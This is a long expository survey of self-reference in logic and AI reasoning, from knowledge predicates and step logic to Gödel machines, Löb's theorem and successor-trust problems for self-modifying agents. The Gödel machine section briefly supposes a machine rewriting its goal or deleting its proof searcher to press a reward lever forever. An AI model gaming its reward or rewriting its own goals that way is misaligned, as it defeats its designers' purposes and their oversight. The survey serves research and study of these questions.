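How much this achieves depends on P. Bolander points out that the axioms allow P to apply to no sentence at all, which would make every guarded statement beginning "for every x" trivially true. For this reason he considered the published theorem almost a trivial consequence of the earlier one, though he added that Morreau and Kraus intended something stronger and did not use an empty P in their own model. In his version of the proof, P picks out the regular sentences. Guarded statements then have real content, but they cover only regular sentences,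 which exclude any sentence with a guarded variable under K.

### Following a sentence through a graph

Bolander's method uses a dependency graph, which shows how the truth value of each sentence depends on others. An arrow leads from a negation to the sentence it negates, from "p and q" to p and to q, and from a general statement to each of its instances. For every sentence p to which we want to apply Tarski's schema, an arrow also leads from K('p') to p. Bolander calls a sentence self-referential if following the arrows from it can lead back to it.

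For example, let φ be "every sentence with property D is unknown", where only φ has property D. One path from φ leads to the instance "if φ has property D, then φ is not known", then to "φ is not known", then to "φ is known", and back to φ. The path crosses a negation once per loop, so whichever truth value we give φ, following the path reverses it.

Bolander used a theorem from logic programming, where researchers use similar graphs to check whether a set of rules has a consistent interpretation. The theorem guarantees a model if no path crosses negations infinitely many times. Every path among regular sentences ends, because each step either simplifies the sentence or removes a layer of quotation, and no sentence has infinitely many layers. In the resulting model, K('p') holds exactly when p does, for every regular sentence p, and all the principles of knowledge and belief follow.

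The agent in this model knows every regular truth. The model shows that the principles are consistent with one another, but not that they stay consistent when we add a specific admission of ignorance, such as "I do not know Mike's number", because the agent has no such gap in its knowledge.

The graph also shows that some cycles are harmless. One example is "I know something about love", or ∃x (AboutLove(x) ∧ K(x)). If this sentence is about love, one of its instances is "this sentence is about love and I know it", which leads back to the original sentence. This cycle crosses no negation, so we can assign a truth value without contradiction, as with "This sentence is true". Bolander's theorem therefore allows K(x) without a guard as long as it isn't inside a negation. Tarski's schema is consistent for all sentences that meet this condition or use the guard, provided the underlying theory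 has a model in which every object has a name.

This extension applies only to Tarski's schema, not to the full list of principles about knowledge. Those principles contain implications, and an implication places one of its parts inside a negation, so Bolander's derivation of the principles from the schema doesn't work for every newly allowed sentence.

Bolander gives the example ∃x (A(x) ∧ ¬K(x)), "there is a sentence with property A that I do not know", which falls just outside the permitted class. If this sentence is the only one with property A, it is a version of the knower sentence, and applying the schema to it leads to a contradiction. But if A means "is about jazz", an agent could have good reason to say it. The two sentences have the same form, so a rule based on form must either exclude both or require a guard in both. Kripke's example of Nixon and Jones raised the same difficulty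 for truth.

The table shows which sentences each theorem covers. "With guard" means that the sentence must be limited to sentences with property P.

| Sentence | Des Rivières and Levesque | Morreau and Kraus | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| I do not know Mike's number. | yes | yes | yes |
| I know something about love. | no | with guard | yes |
| There is something about jazz that I do not know. | no | with guard | with guard |
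| The system says only what it believes. | no | with guard | with guard |
| I do not know this sentence. | no | no | no |

### What the agent can still say about itself

Regular sentences are enough for the plan to telephone Mike. Both "I do not know Mike's number" and "if someone's number is in the directory and I look it up, I will know it" are regular. The variables in the second sentence stand for people and telephone numbers, not for things the agent knows. A first-order modal logic could also express the plan. An agent can therefore work out what information it lacks, and how to get it, without the kind of self-reference that produced the paradoxes.

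Perlis's original example is more demanding because the reasoner, on discovering that B was false, draws a conclusion about all its beliefs, and regular sentences can't express that conclusion. With the guard, the reasoner can say that some of its beliefs are false, but if P picks out only the regular sentences, this statement covers only regular beliefs. It therefore misses one of the reasoner's mistakes, the belief that "all my beliefs are true", which isn't regular. The guard divides the reasoner's beliefs into two levels even though the reasoner has a single language.

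Perlis's truth predicate has no such division. In his language, "some of my beliefs are false" is a single sentence about all the agent's beliefs, including that one. By the star rule, it is true exactly when the negation of one of those beliefs is true, which is its ordinary meaning. Of these remedies, his lets an agent say the most about its own errors. However, it is a theory of truth, and his theories of belief still force a choice between extensive introspection and trust in particular beliefs, such as the one about the elder brother.

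All these theorems show that certain principles are consistent with each other, but not that a program could use them to reach useful conclusions in a reasonable time. Bolander explicitly set that question aside. The theorems also describe what an agent believes at a single time or once it has finished reasoning, whereas the reasoner in Perlis's example has to remember that it once believed B and no longer does.

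## Reasoning in time, noticing errors and saying "I", 1988 to 2010

A reasoner that remembers its past beliefs has to keep track of time. Jennifer Drapkin (later Elgot-Drapkin) and Perlis had been working on a logic for such reasoners since 1986. In *Step-Logics*, they proposed to study the steps an agent takes instead of everything it ever concludes. They wrote a fuller account as a technical report in 1988 and published it two years later as *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis 1990). In their comparison, the usual approach is like a tray into which theorems drop, and a logician asks whether a sentence is in the tray, not when it arrived. But an agent in a changing world never has a final set of conclusions. It has to act on those it has reached so far, and the world keeps changing while it thinks.

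### A logic with a clock

In step logic, every inference takes one time step. If an agent believes p and p → q at step 5, it believes q at step 6. The agent also has a clock, so at step 5 it believes Now(5), meaning "it is now step 5", and at step 6 it replaces this belief with Now(6). It keeps most of its other beliefs from one step to the next, unless it finds that they contradict each other, and it can receive new observations at any step.

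The agent can also reason about what it believed earlier. K(5, 'p') means that it believed p at step 5. If it didn't believe p then, it can conclude ¬K(5, 'p') at step 6 at the earliest. It can't do so at step 5 because it would first have to finish its set of beliefs for that step, and adding the conclusion would change the set. The agent also can't list the infinitely many sentences it doesn't believe, so it checks only sentences that already occur inside its beliefs, as q occurs in p → q. This means it can't notice that it doesn't know something it has never considered.

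Because the conclusion includes a time, it stays true if the agent learns p later. The agent with exactly two beliefs could use the same solution if its language let it count its beliefs. At step 6 it could believe that it had exactly two beliefs at step 5, which remains true however many it acquires. With this solution, the agent's knowledge of itself is always slightly out of date. Bolander's proof against perfect introspection does not apply directly, because in that proof beliefs and beliefs about those beliefs belong to a single timeless set.

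### A contradiction that does not spread

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the spread from one contradiction to every sentence the swamping problem. They show how step logic avoids it with an example from the AI researcher Robert Moore. A man reasons that if he had a brother he would know it, and since he doesn't know of one, he has none. In step logic his rule is:

For every x, if it is now step x, and at step x − 1 I did not believe that I have a brother, then I have no brother.

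Suppose that at step 1 he has this rule and believes that his parents have two sons and that, if they do, he has a brother. He has not yet combined these two beliefs.

| Step | What changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | He believes "I have a brother". | It follows from his beliefs about his parents' sons. |
| 2 | He believes "At step 1 I did not believe that I have a brother". | He looked back at step 1. |
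| 3 | He believes "I have no brother". | His rule applies to Now(2) and what he found by looking back. |
| 4 | He believes "At step 3 I had two contradictory beliefs". | He compared his beliefs at step 3. |
| 5 | He no longer believes "I have no brother". | He doesn't carry over beliefs that he has found to be contradictory. |

At step 5 he drops "I have a brother" as an inherited belief too, but he immediately derives it again from the facts about his parents. He can't derive "I have no brother" again, because his rule requires that he lacked the belief in a brother one step earlier, and he has had that belief since step 2.

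The contradiction has not led him to believe that the moon is made of cheese. To derive that, he would need a premise such as "if I have a brother, then if I have no brother, the moon is made of cheese". This is a logical truth, but this version of step logic doesn't normally supply the agent with logical truths. The agent also draws only a finite number of conclusions at each step, so even harmful ones spread gradually. He keeps a record of contradicting himself at step 3, so he can reason about having been wrong, as Perlis wanted.

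The agent withdraws the two clashing beliefs, but not the premises behind them. This is enough here because one conclusion depended on outdated information. If the man also believed that he was an only child, and that only children have no brothers, he would derive both conclusions again at every step. He would have to trace them to their premises and decide which premise to reject, and Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis left that for future work.

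The result also depends on how the rule is worded. Here is a logically equivalent version:

For every x, if it is now step x and I did not believe at step x − 1 that I have a brother, then I have no brother.

From this the man can conclude at step 3 that if he did not believe he had a brother at step 1, he has none. He keeps this conclusion because it no longer mentions the current time, and he also keeps the true record that he had no such belief at step 1. He therefore concludes again at every later step that he has no brother.

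Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran their examples on a computer, but the examples were very small. They proved that an agent given only logical truths that don't mention "Now" never contradicts itself. For agents with fallible beliefs, they could only conjecture that some powerful version of the logic always regains consistency after a finite number of contradictory observations. They also questioned whether an agent should always try to resolve a contradiction. If Dudley has to rescue Nell from an oncoming train, he may do better to set the contradiction aside and act quickly.

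Perlis and his colleagues later generalised step logics and renamed them active logics. Perlis pointed out in 2008 that active logic uses the same machinery to derive q from p and p → q as to record a contradiction. The agent reasons about the world and about its own reasoning in one language, without the separate levels that made everyday plans awkward in earlier systems.

### Noting an anomaly and responding to it

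Active logic detects direct contradictions, but most of a robot's problems are less explicit. Michael Anderson and Perlis (2005) proposed a more general strategy, the metacognitive loop, in which a system detects a problem, assesses it, and guides a response. They intended the loop to remedy brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail in situations their designers did not foresee.

In 2008, Perlis described the loop as a module that compares expectations with observations and recommends responses, which the rest of the system has to carry out. The module needs little information about the system beyond some of the expected results of the system's actions and some of its sensor readings. Perlis thought a modest list of common failures and remedies would cover a wide range of cases. If a sensor seems unreliable, the module can recommend taking more readings or using another sensor. If two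 pieces of data conflict, it can suggest looking for further evidence or asking for help. If the system lacks a skill, it can recommend training, monitor progress, and advise when to stop.

In McCarthy's heating system with the stuck valve, a metacognitive loop would have expected the upstairs rooms to cool after the controller closed the valve. When they stayed hot, it could have noted the mismatch, concluded that the valve was probably faulty, and recommended reporting it.

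Reinforcement learning offers a way to test the idea. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to prefer the actions that have brought rewards. If the environment changes, its old preferences can mislead it, and it may need many bad results to unlearn them. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) added metacognitive monitoring and control to reinforcement learning to make it more tolerant of such changes. A system with these abilities monitors its own decisions and performance and makes targeted changes to its beliefs or to the components that determine its actions. They concluded that this can play an important role in helping a system cope with unexpected change.

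That is evidence that self-monitoring is useful, but not that a concept of self is. A monitor can compare expected and actual rewards without representing that the learner is part of the same system. Perlis acknowledged that when one part of a system merely monitors another, the two are in effect separate systems that exchange information. He thought the monitoring loop might come closer to real self-reference if it also had to catch its own mistakes.

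Researchers still work on learners that monitor themselves. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a method that tracks how stable the learning process is, restricts learning when the process can't be trusted, and lets trust recover.

### The shopper and the leaking robot

A monitor built into a robot doesn't need to identify which robot it is monitoring, but identifying the robot becomes a problem when information about it comes from somewhere else.

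Perlis introduces the problem with an example that the philosopher John Perry published in 1979. A shopper notices a trail of sugar on the floor and pushes his cart around the shop, looking for the person whose cart is leaking. Eventually he realises that he is that person. He already believed that someone's cart was leaking, and this belief was about him, but he stops and looks in his own cart only when he comes to believe "I am making the mess".

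A description cannot replace "I". If the shopper believes that the shopper in the blue coat is making the mess, he will check his own cart only if he also believes that he is the shopper in the blue coat. Perry therefore called "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. "Now" has a similar role in active logic. An agent may have stored that its train leaves at step 90, but to know that it must leave for the station, it must also believe that it is now step 80.

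Perlis turns this into a question about robot design. A robot hears that robot 17 is leaking oil, and it is robot 17. How does it come to act? It could reason like this:

1. Robot 17 is leaking oil.
2. I am robot 17.
3. So I am leaking oil.
4. If I am leaking oil, I should stop and call for repairs.
5. So I should stop and call for repairs.

The robot hears the first sentence, and its designer can supply the fourth as a general rule. Like unit 7 with its flat battery, the robot needs the second sentence before it can apply the rule to itself. The designer could store that sentence too, or the robot could infer it, for example from a report that robot 17 is alone in the warehouse and its own observation that it is the only robot there.

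The robot must also be able to act on the last sentence. "I should stop" has to stop its own wheels, whereas "robot 12 should stop" might make it send a message. If the designer connected the sentence "robot 17 should stop" directly to the robot's motors, "robot 17" would function as "I". Bolander's constant 0, which each agent uses as its default name for itself, could also function as "I" if the designer gave it the same connection.

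### Weak and strong self-reference

Perlis thought that an intelligent robot would need more than this. His 1997 paper *Consciousness as Self-Function* describes Ralph, a robot with a broken arm. If Ralph's designer links the word "I" to Ralph's body, Ralph can work out that he needs a new arm and order one. But he could order an arm for a robot called Sue in the same way if he knew which factory built her, so his reasoning doesn't depend on the broken arm being his own. Adding that "I" means the robot with a certain serial number would only give Ralph another description.

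This argument works for ordering parts but less well for other actions. Ralph may have to hold still while someone fits the arm, which he can do only by controlling his own motors. A link between "I" and his body seems to be enough for this.

Perlis also made an argument about deadlines. If Ralph needs the arm within 24 hours, he has to monitor how long he spends deciding how to get it. Monitoring also takes time, so he has to monitor that too, and so on. If a separate module handled each level, the series would never end. Perlis concluded that Ralph must treat all of this as a single activity of his own, including the thought that he is doing so. In 2008 Perlis gave an example of such a thought: this activity is taking too long and must stop, including this reasoning about it.

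He called this ability strong self-reference. An agent has it when it performs an action and meets three conditions:

- It models its performance of the action.
- This modelling is part of the performance.
- The model includes the fact that the modelling is part of the performance.

Perlis called these conditions very rough, and knew of no one who had built or even tried to build such a machine. In 2008 he wrote that he and his colleagues had not built one either, and had not tried very hard.

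The deadline argument is weaker than it looks, because active logic already avoids much of the regress. Its clock advances by one step with every round of inference, whether the agent is thinking about the arm or about the time. One rule, such as "if it is now step 90, stop deliberating and order the arm", therefore covers the time spent on every level. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!*, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wrote with Michael Miller, similarly treats planning as one of the agent's actions, much as Doyle had done, and argues that many tasks require an agent to recognise itself as a reasoner. But Perlis himself said that active logic had no sharp notion of a self, so it seems an agent can keep to a deadline without meeting his three conditions.

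Perlis also contrasted strong self-reference with the self-reference of logic, which he considered weak. "This sentence is false" is about itself only because people take "this" to mean the sentence itself. Gödel's sentence G, he argued, does not really refer to anything. The proof consists of manipulating symbols, and numbers stand for sentences only because logicians have agreed on a code. Perlis concluded that nothing refers to anything unless some agent intends it to. He claimed that an agent can have such intentions only if it can refer to itself, so all reference depends on strong self-reference.

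Damjan Bojadžiev replied that ordinary formal self-reference already has the structure Perlis was looking for. People have to decide what the symbols of a formal language stand for, but sentences that refer to themselves need no special arrangement. The same code that makes one number stand for "0 = 0" makes another stand for the Gödel sentence G. If G doesn't refer to itself, then no formal sentence refers to anything, and the problem is with formal reference in general. G also applies a self-referential process to itself, which Bojadžiev took as a model of what Perlis meant by a self and compared to recognising oneself in a mirror.

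The reply is convincing about the structure. As the diagonal lemma shows, such a sentence contains a recipe for producing its own code, whether or not anyone is thinking about it. But Perlis's conditions are about an activity, and G does nothing. A program built with Kleene's recursion theorem comes closer, because it can use its own code while running. But that code stays the same throughout the run, so it doesn't record what the program is doing now or how long it has taken. A 3-Lisp program can inspect its current state, but has no built-in way to represent a deadline in the world.

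Perlis's wider claim, that consciousness consists of strong self-reference, is much more speculative. He admitted that he had no precise definition of strong self-reference and had not explained in detail how experience could arise from it. A designer can accept that a robot needs the belief "I am robot 17" without taking a position on Perlis's claim about consciousness.

### Robots without a self-model

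In 1995 McCarthy listed what a robot should be able to observe about its own mind, again using his example of a telephone number. The robot should be able to tell whether it knows someone's number, so that it can look the number up if it doesn't. It should keep a journal of its past beliefs, observations and actions. Active logic's dated records are a small part of such a journal. The robot should also be able to observe its goals and intentions and form sentences about them. A program that works through a list of subgoals but can't inspect the list would not meet this last requirement.

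Some roboticists thought this was the wrong way to build a robot. Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that competent action does not require an explicit model of the world, a central reasoner or symbols. Earlier robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model, planned a route through the model, and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in specially prepared surroundings that hardly changed. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model", so he preferred to have a robot consult its sensors continually.

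His best example is Herbert, a robot built by Jonathan Connell to collect soda cans in an office. Herbert kept no information for more than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour didn't communicate with one another. After one module had steered the robot up to a can, the arm's module started the arm moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. To find its way back, Herbert followed one set of rules for turning at doors when its hand was empty and another when it was holding something. Herbert didn't make maps or plan paths, although observers thought it did.

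According to Brooks, Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, found them in tens of trials, and navigated reliably for many hours. It did all its tasks together in one final demonstration. This is good evidence that some behaviour that looks planned needs neither a plan nor a self-model, though the evidence is thinner for the whole task than for its parts.

Brooks was also sceptical of introspection. He dismissed as a fad the idea that all of a system's reasoning should be available to a meta-reasoner, since people have no such access to their own perception and movement. He cited patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres. When one hemisphere lacked the information to explain what the person was doing, it made up an explanation and apparently believed it. People can therefore act intelligently without complete or accurate introspection. But this doesn't show that limited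 introspection is useless, or that a person could plan how to find a telephone number without noticing that they don't know it.

Brooks denied that he had ruled out all representation. He objected to central models made of symbols, but allowed partial ones suited to a particular task. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, for instance, found its way with a map of landmarks that it built, though no central program controlled the map. Brooks also approved of representations that describe things by their relation to the robot. Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, represented "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", whichever bee that was, rather than a particular bee such as "Bee-27".

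The words "me" and "now" in that label are there for human readers. Pengi doesn't need a symbol "I", because everything it represents in this way is already related to Pengi. Smith's record "obstacle ahead" works for the same reason. If robot 17 had an oil sensor wired to its brakes, it too could stop without knowing which robot it was.

Herbert would need that knowledge if the news reached it by radio, as a sentence about "robot 17", because it has no way to connect such a sentence with its own body. It would also have trouble with a fault that lasts longer than its memory. Without expectations or a record of the past hour, a robot can't notice that it has spent the hour trying to pick up the same can. Brooks considered Herbert's lack of expectations an advantage, because it let the robot respond to whatever happened. He believed that his approach could eventually account for all of human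 intelligence, and he called this an empirical question. Herbert doesn't settle it, because collecting cans never required the robot to use another robot's report or to discover that it had been failing.

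## Can an agent trust its own proofs? 2003 to 2016

Herbert acted without any description of itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine at the opposite extreme, with a complete description of its own hardware and code. It may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after using this description to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. Such a proof is difficult if the rewritten program also acts on proofs, because the machine then has to judge proofs that nobody has found yet.

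### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The designer also supplies axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the memory contains at the start (including both programs), what the environment may be like, and the machine's goal, such as maximizing expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The machine's software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that the two-line Python program could print itself.

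The proof searcher tries many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the memory. Each observation includes its time, as in "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555", like the dated beliefs of active logic. The machine doesn't record a part of its memory if reading that part would change it.

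A rewrite takes four steps:

1. One of the small programs writes a candidate for the new code.
2. It also writes a proof that, at a stated time in the near future, running the candidate will have a higher expected value, by the machine's goal, than not running it.
3. The machine checks that the proof ends in a statement of this form and that there is still enough time.
4. At the stated time it runs the candidate, which can overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

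The machine could even replace its goal if the change were better according to the old goal. If the best policy were to press a lever as fast as possible forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time.

The searcher divides its time among the small programs according to probabilities set at the start, so it takes at most a constant factor longer to find a proof than the fastest of them would alone. That factor can be enormous. With ten kinds of instruction, a program 20 instructions long starts with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ and receives roughly that share of the time. Schmidhuber expected the machine to reduce such delays by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher must first find a proof that the rewrite would help.

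### What the optimality claim assumes

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that it has a higher expected value than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because the machine keeps searching if it doesn't run a candidate rewrite, so the value of not running it already takes into account every rewrite the machine might find later. The machine runs the candidate only if doing so has a higher expected value.

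He gives the example of a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It can probably prove that setting off now is better than spending the next half hour finding the best route. So a program can be "globally optimal" in his sense even if a better one exists, as long as looking for the better one isn't worth the time.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it really needs the statements the machine acts on to be true. A consistent theory can prove falsehoods. If arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove Gödel's sentence G, so we can add ¬G as an axiom without causing a contradiction, even though ¬G is false. A consistent theory can't prove a falsehood about the result of a finite calculation, so consistency may be enough for a short-lived machine in a world that its axioms describe correctly. But consistent axioms can also be wrong about the world.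 If they give the shops' closing time as 8.30 when it is actually 8, the machine may prove that a useless trip is worthwhile.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. Schmidhuber accepted that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. This limit matters most for his claim that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Suppose the new program also contains a proof searcher and makes only rewrites it has proved worthwhile. To trust those rewrites on that basis, the original machine would have to assume that what the new program proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents it from assuming this in general.

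### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It concerns any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves Prov('p') → p, then T proves p. The proof uses three facts about provability in T:

- (a) If T proves a sentence q, it also proves Prov('q'), because it can check the proof.
- (b) T proves Prov('q → r') → (Prov('q') → Prov('r')), because two proofs can be joined into one.
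- (c) T proves Prov('q') → Prov('Prov('q')'). This is fact (a), carried out inside T.

Suppose T proves Prov('p') → p. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence θ that is provably equivalent to "if θ is provable, then p". T then proves each of the following:

1. θ ↔ (Prov('θ') → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Prov('θ → (Prov('θ') → p)'), from 1 by (a).
3. Prov('θ') → Prov('Prov('θ') → p'), from 2 by (b).
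4. Prov('θ') → (Prov('Prov('θ')') → Prov('p')), from 3 by (b).
5. Prov('θ') → Prov('Prov('θ')'), by (c).
6. Prov('θ') → Prov('p'), from 4 and 5.
7. Prov('θ') → p, from 6 and the supposition.
8. θ, from 1 and 7.
9. Prov('θ'), from 8 by (a).
10. p, from 7 and 9.

If p is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem applies when T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this means that 0 = 1 is not provable, so T is consistent. But by Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

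The sentence p can be about anything, including tanks and valves. Under the theorem, an agent can still use a proof it already has by asserting the conclusion. FOL's reflection principle worked this way, as a rule for theorems already proved. The theorem becomes a problem when an agent has to reason about proofs it doesn't have.

### A controller that cannot approve its replacement

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that acts only on proof and wants to build a successor. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

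Suppose a controller has to keep a tank from overflowing. It reasons in a theory T, and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the tank won't overflow if it does. It now considers handing over to a faster controller with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. Let Safe(v) be the sentence "if the new controller opens valve v, the tank will not overflow". The old controller would like to argue as follows:

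1. The new controller opens a valve v only if it has proved Safe(v) in T.
2. So if it opens v, then Prov('Safe(v)').
3. If Prov('Safe(v)'), then Safe(v).
4. So if it opens v, the tank will not overflow.

The old controller can prove the first two lines from the new controller's code. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a valve v only if it also proves Safe(v).

Suppose Safe(1) has a proof ten thousand pages long. The old controller could approve opening valve 1 by finding this proof itself, but the new controller was meant to do that work. Safe(2) has no proof, so the new controller will never open valve 2. The old controller can't prove this by showing that Safe(2) is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if T proved that any sentence was unprovable, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

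The old controller has no particular reason to doubt the new one, since the two are equally reliable and the old controller already acts on its own proofs. But it can't prove in T that proofs in T are reliable, and its rule lets it act only on what it can prove.

Real machines can search only for proofs of limited length, but this doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed limit, T can prove "if Safe(1) has a proof of at most this length, then Safe(1)" by checking every proof up to that length. If one of them proves Safe(1), the conclusion follows, and otherwise the condition is false. But this takes longer than the search the old controller was meant to delegate. A general argument that covered all large limits at once would be quicker, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to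 study programs that read each other's code. Roughly, if a theory can show for every large limit k that a claim about k is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then for large enough k the claim already has such a proof. The paper also weakens the theorem's assumptions about the proof system. The length of a proof that another proof exists need only grow as a polynomial in the other proof's length, so the result doesn't depend on unusually efficient proof checking.

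### Treating "provable" as good enough

One response is to change the rule for acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) discusses a version of the problem in which a machine is allowed to act once it has proved a certain sentence, and it builds an assistant that only looks for proofs. If the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence, the machine can't act on the report without checking the proof line by line. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that an astronomically long proof exists.

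The designer can fix both cases by letting the machine act on "p is provable" wherever it could act on p, but Weaver describes two others that this doesn't cover.

The machine may prove "p, or p is provable". Either half would be enough for it to act, but it may be unable to prove either half separately.

The agent may also need a general statement, such as "the tank doesn't overflow in any hour n". Even if it proves that the statement about hour n is provable for every n, it still can't conclude that the tank never overflows. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can always make this inference, using the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can show that every instance is provable, because either a finite check proves that n isn't the code of such a proof, or n is the code of one and the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could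 then conclude that no n codes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

Weaver's solution is a predicate he calls assertibility, which means having a perfect rational justification. His main principle, capture, is that if p holds, then p is assertible. He does not assume the converse, release, because accepting it would mean accepting all justifications at once, including any that relied on release itself.

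Omitting release blocks the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture, but L also implies that it is not assertible, so ¬L follows. By capture, ¬L is assertible. With release, ¬L would also imply that L isn't assertible, which is equivalent to L, and we would have a contradiction. Weaver also has to give up the law that every sentence is either true or false, at least for sentences about assertibility, because that law would let him prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

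Perlis had made the opposite choice for truth, keeping a principle like release and giving up one like capture. Weaver's system can prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is true, it never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

The designer then lets the machine act on "p is assertible" wherever it could act on p. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine concludes that p is assertible and acts. The "or" and the general statement also work, because Weaver's axioms let a machine that has justified every instance treat the general statement as justified. But the machine still cannot conclude p. It may act only because the designer wrote a rule that allows it to, and the designer justifies that rule with a proof from outside the system. The proof assumes that the arithmetic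 inside the system is true. People who trust the system can thus pass on some of their trust to the machine.

Weaver conceded that this doesn't solve the controller's problem. The controller has to approve in advance everything its replacement might do, rather than use one proof by an assistant. His simplest suggestion was to forbid the second machine to act, so that it remains an assistant.

### Weaker successors and the button nobody presses

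Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but not what it can prove about a weaker theory. Let T₀ be arithmetic plus the facts about the tank. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A controller that uses T₅ can then approve one that uses T₄, since line 3 of the argument is now about proofs in T₄.

The drawback is that each generation can prove less than the one before. After five replacements the controller uses T₀ and can't approve a successor this way. A designer could start at T₁₀₀₀ but would still have to choose the number in advance. It's also an odd form of self-improvement, because the machine may get faster but can never adopt stronger axioms this way.

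Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none has deductive power below a chosen level. He called the constructions clever but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor". The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong.

Suppose a button has to be pressed at some point, no matter when. An endless series of agents each gets one turn, and each may either press the button or leave it to the next. An agent acts only if it has proved that the button will be pressed, and it can trust its successor's proofs. At turn n, the agent reasons like this:

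1. The next agent will do something only if it has proved that someone will then press the button, either at turn n + 1 or later.
2. What the next agent proves is true.
3. So whatever the next agent does, someone will press the button at turn n + 1 or later.
4. So I can leave the button alone.

Every agent can follow the same reasoning. If they all do, each has proved that someone will press the button, and nobody ever does.

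A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argues that the mistake is to claim that a later agent will press the button without showing that the chain of delegation ends. In a finite world, or if the first agent ensures that delegation must stop, some agent will press the button. For example, if the deadline is turn 100, the agent at turn 100 has no successor and must press it. The commenter therefore questions whether the paradox needs solving. A deadline does solve it for buttons, but a machine with an open-ended task, which is meant to go on improving itself, may have no natural last generation, in which case its designer has to impose one.

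Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports the more general theorem behind the story, a result by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of theories that contain ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next one is sound (that everything it proves is true), then they all have only nonstandard models, which are interpretations of the axioms that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, "someone presses the button at some turn" can hold because the turn is one of the extra numbers, which no agent ever reaches. The theories may be consistent, but each of them proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

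Weaver offered a nonstandard solution of his own. A goal can be assertible, or it can be assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on. His first agent requires κ₁ layers of assertibility, his second requires κ₂, and each agent requires one more layer than the next. No sequence of ordinary natural numbers decreases forever, but every finite part of this list of requirements is consistent, so the whole list is consistent. Suppose the second agent acts only when it has proved that its action achieves the goal with κ₂ layers of assertibility. In the first agent's system, one can prove that whatever the second agent proves is assertible, which adds one layer and gives the κ₁ layers the first agent requires.

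Each agent may thus activate the next, but this also allows procrastination. The agents could keep activating one another forever, and a goal with κ₁ layers of assertibility in front of it need not be achieved.

### Trusting what you cannot predict

The old controller could avoid the obstacle if it knew that the new one would open valve 1 at noon, because it could then check that one action. But if the old controller had to predict every action, the new one could never be much better than it. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, released a report on this situation, *Vingean Reflection* (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). In it, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent. The title refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't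 predict what a more intelligent mind will do.

People already reason like this. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, who decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched for moves, and had good reason to believe that the search was aimed at winning. The article's rule for formal work on the subject is that an agent may mention its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every valve that the new controller opens is safe to open". Under this rule, the old controller has no particular action to check, so it has to use line 3 of its argument and rely on the way the new controller chooses.

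Deep Blue's programmers had no proof that it would win, which suggests dropping the demand for proof. An agent could instead be 99% sure that its successor's proofs are reliable. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and his colleagues sketch some results of this kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, belongs to the same line of work.

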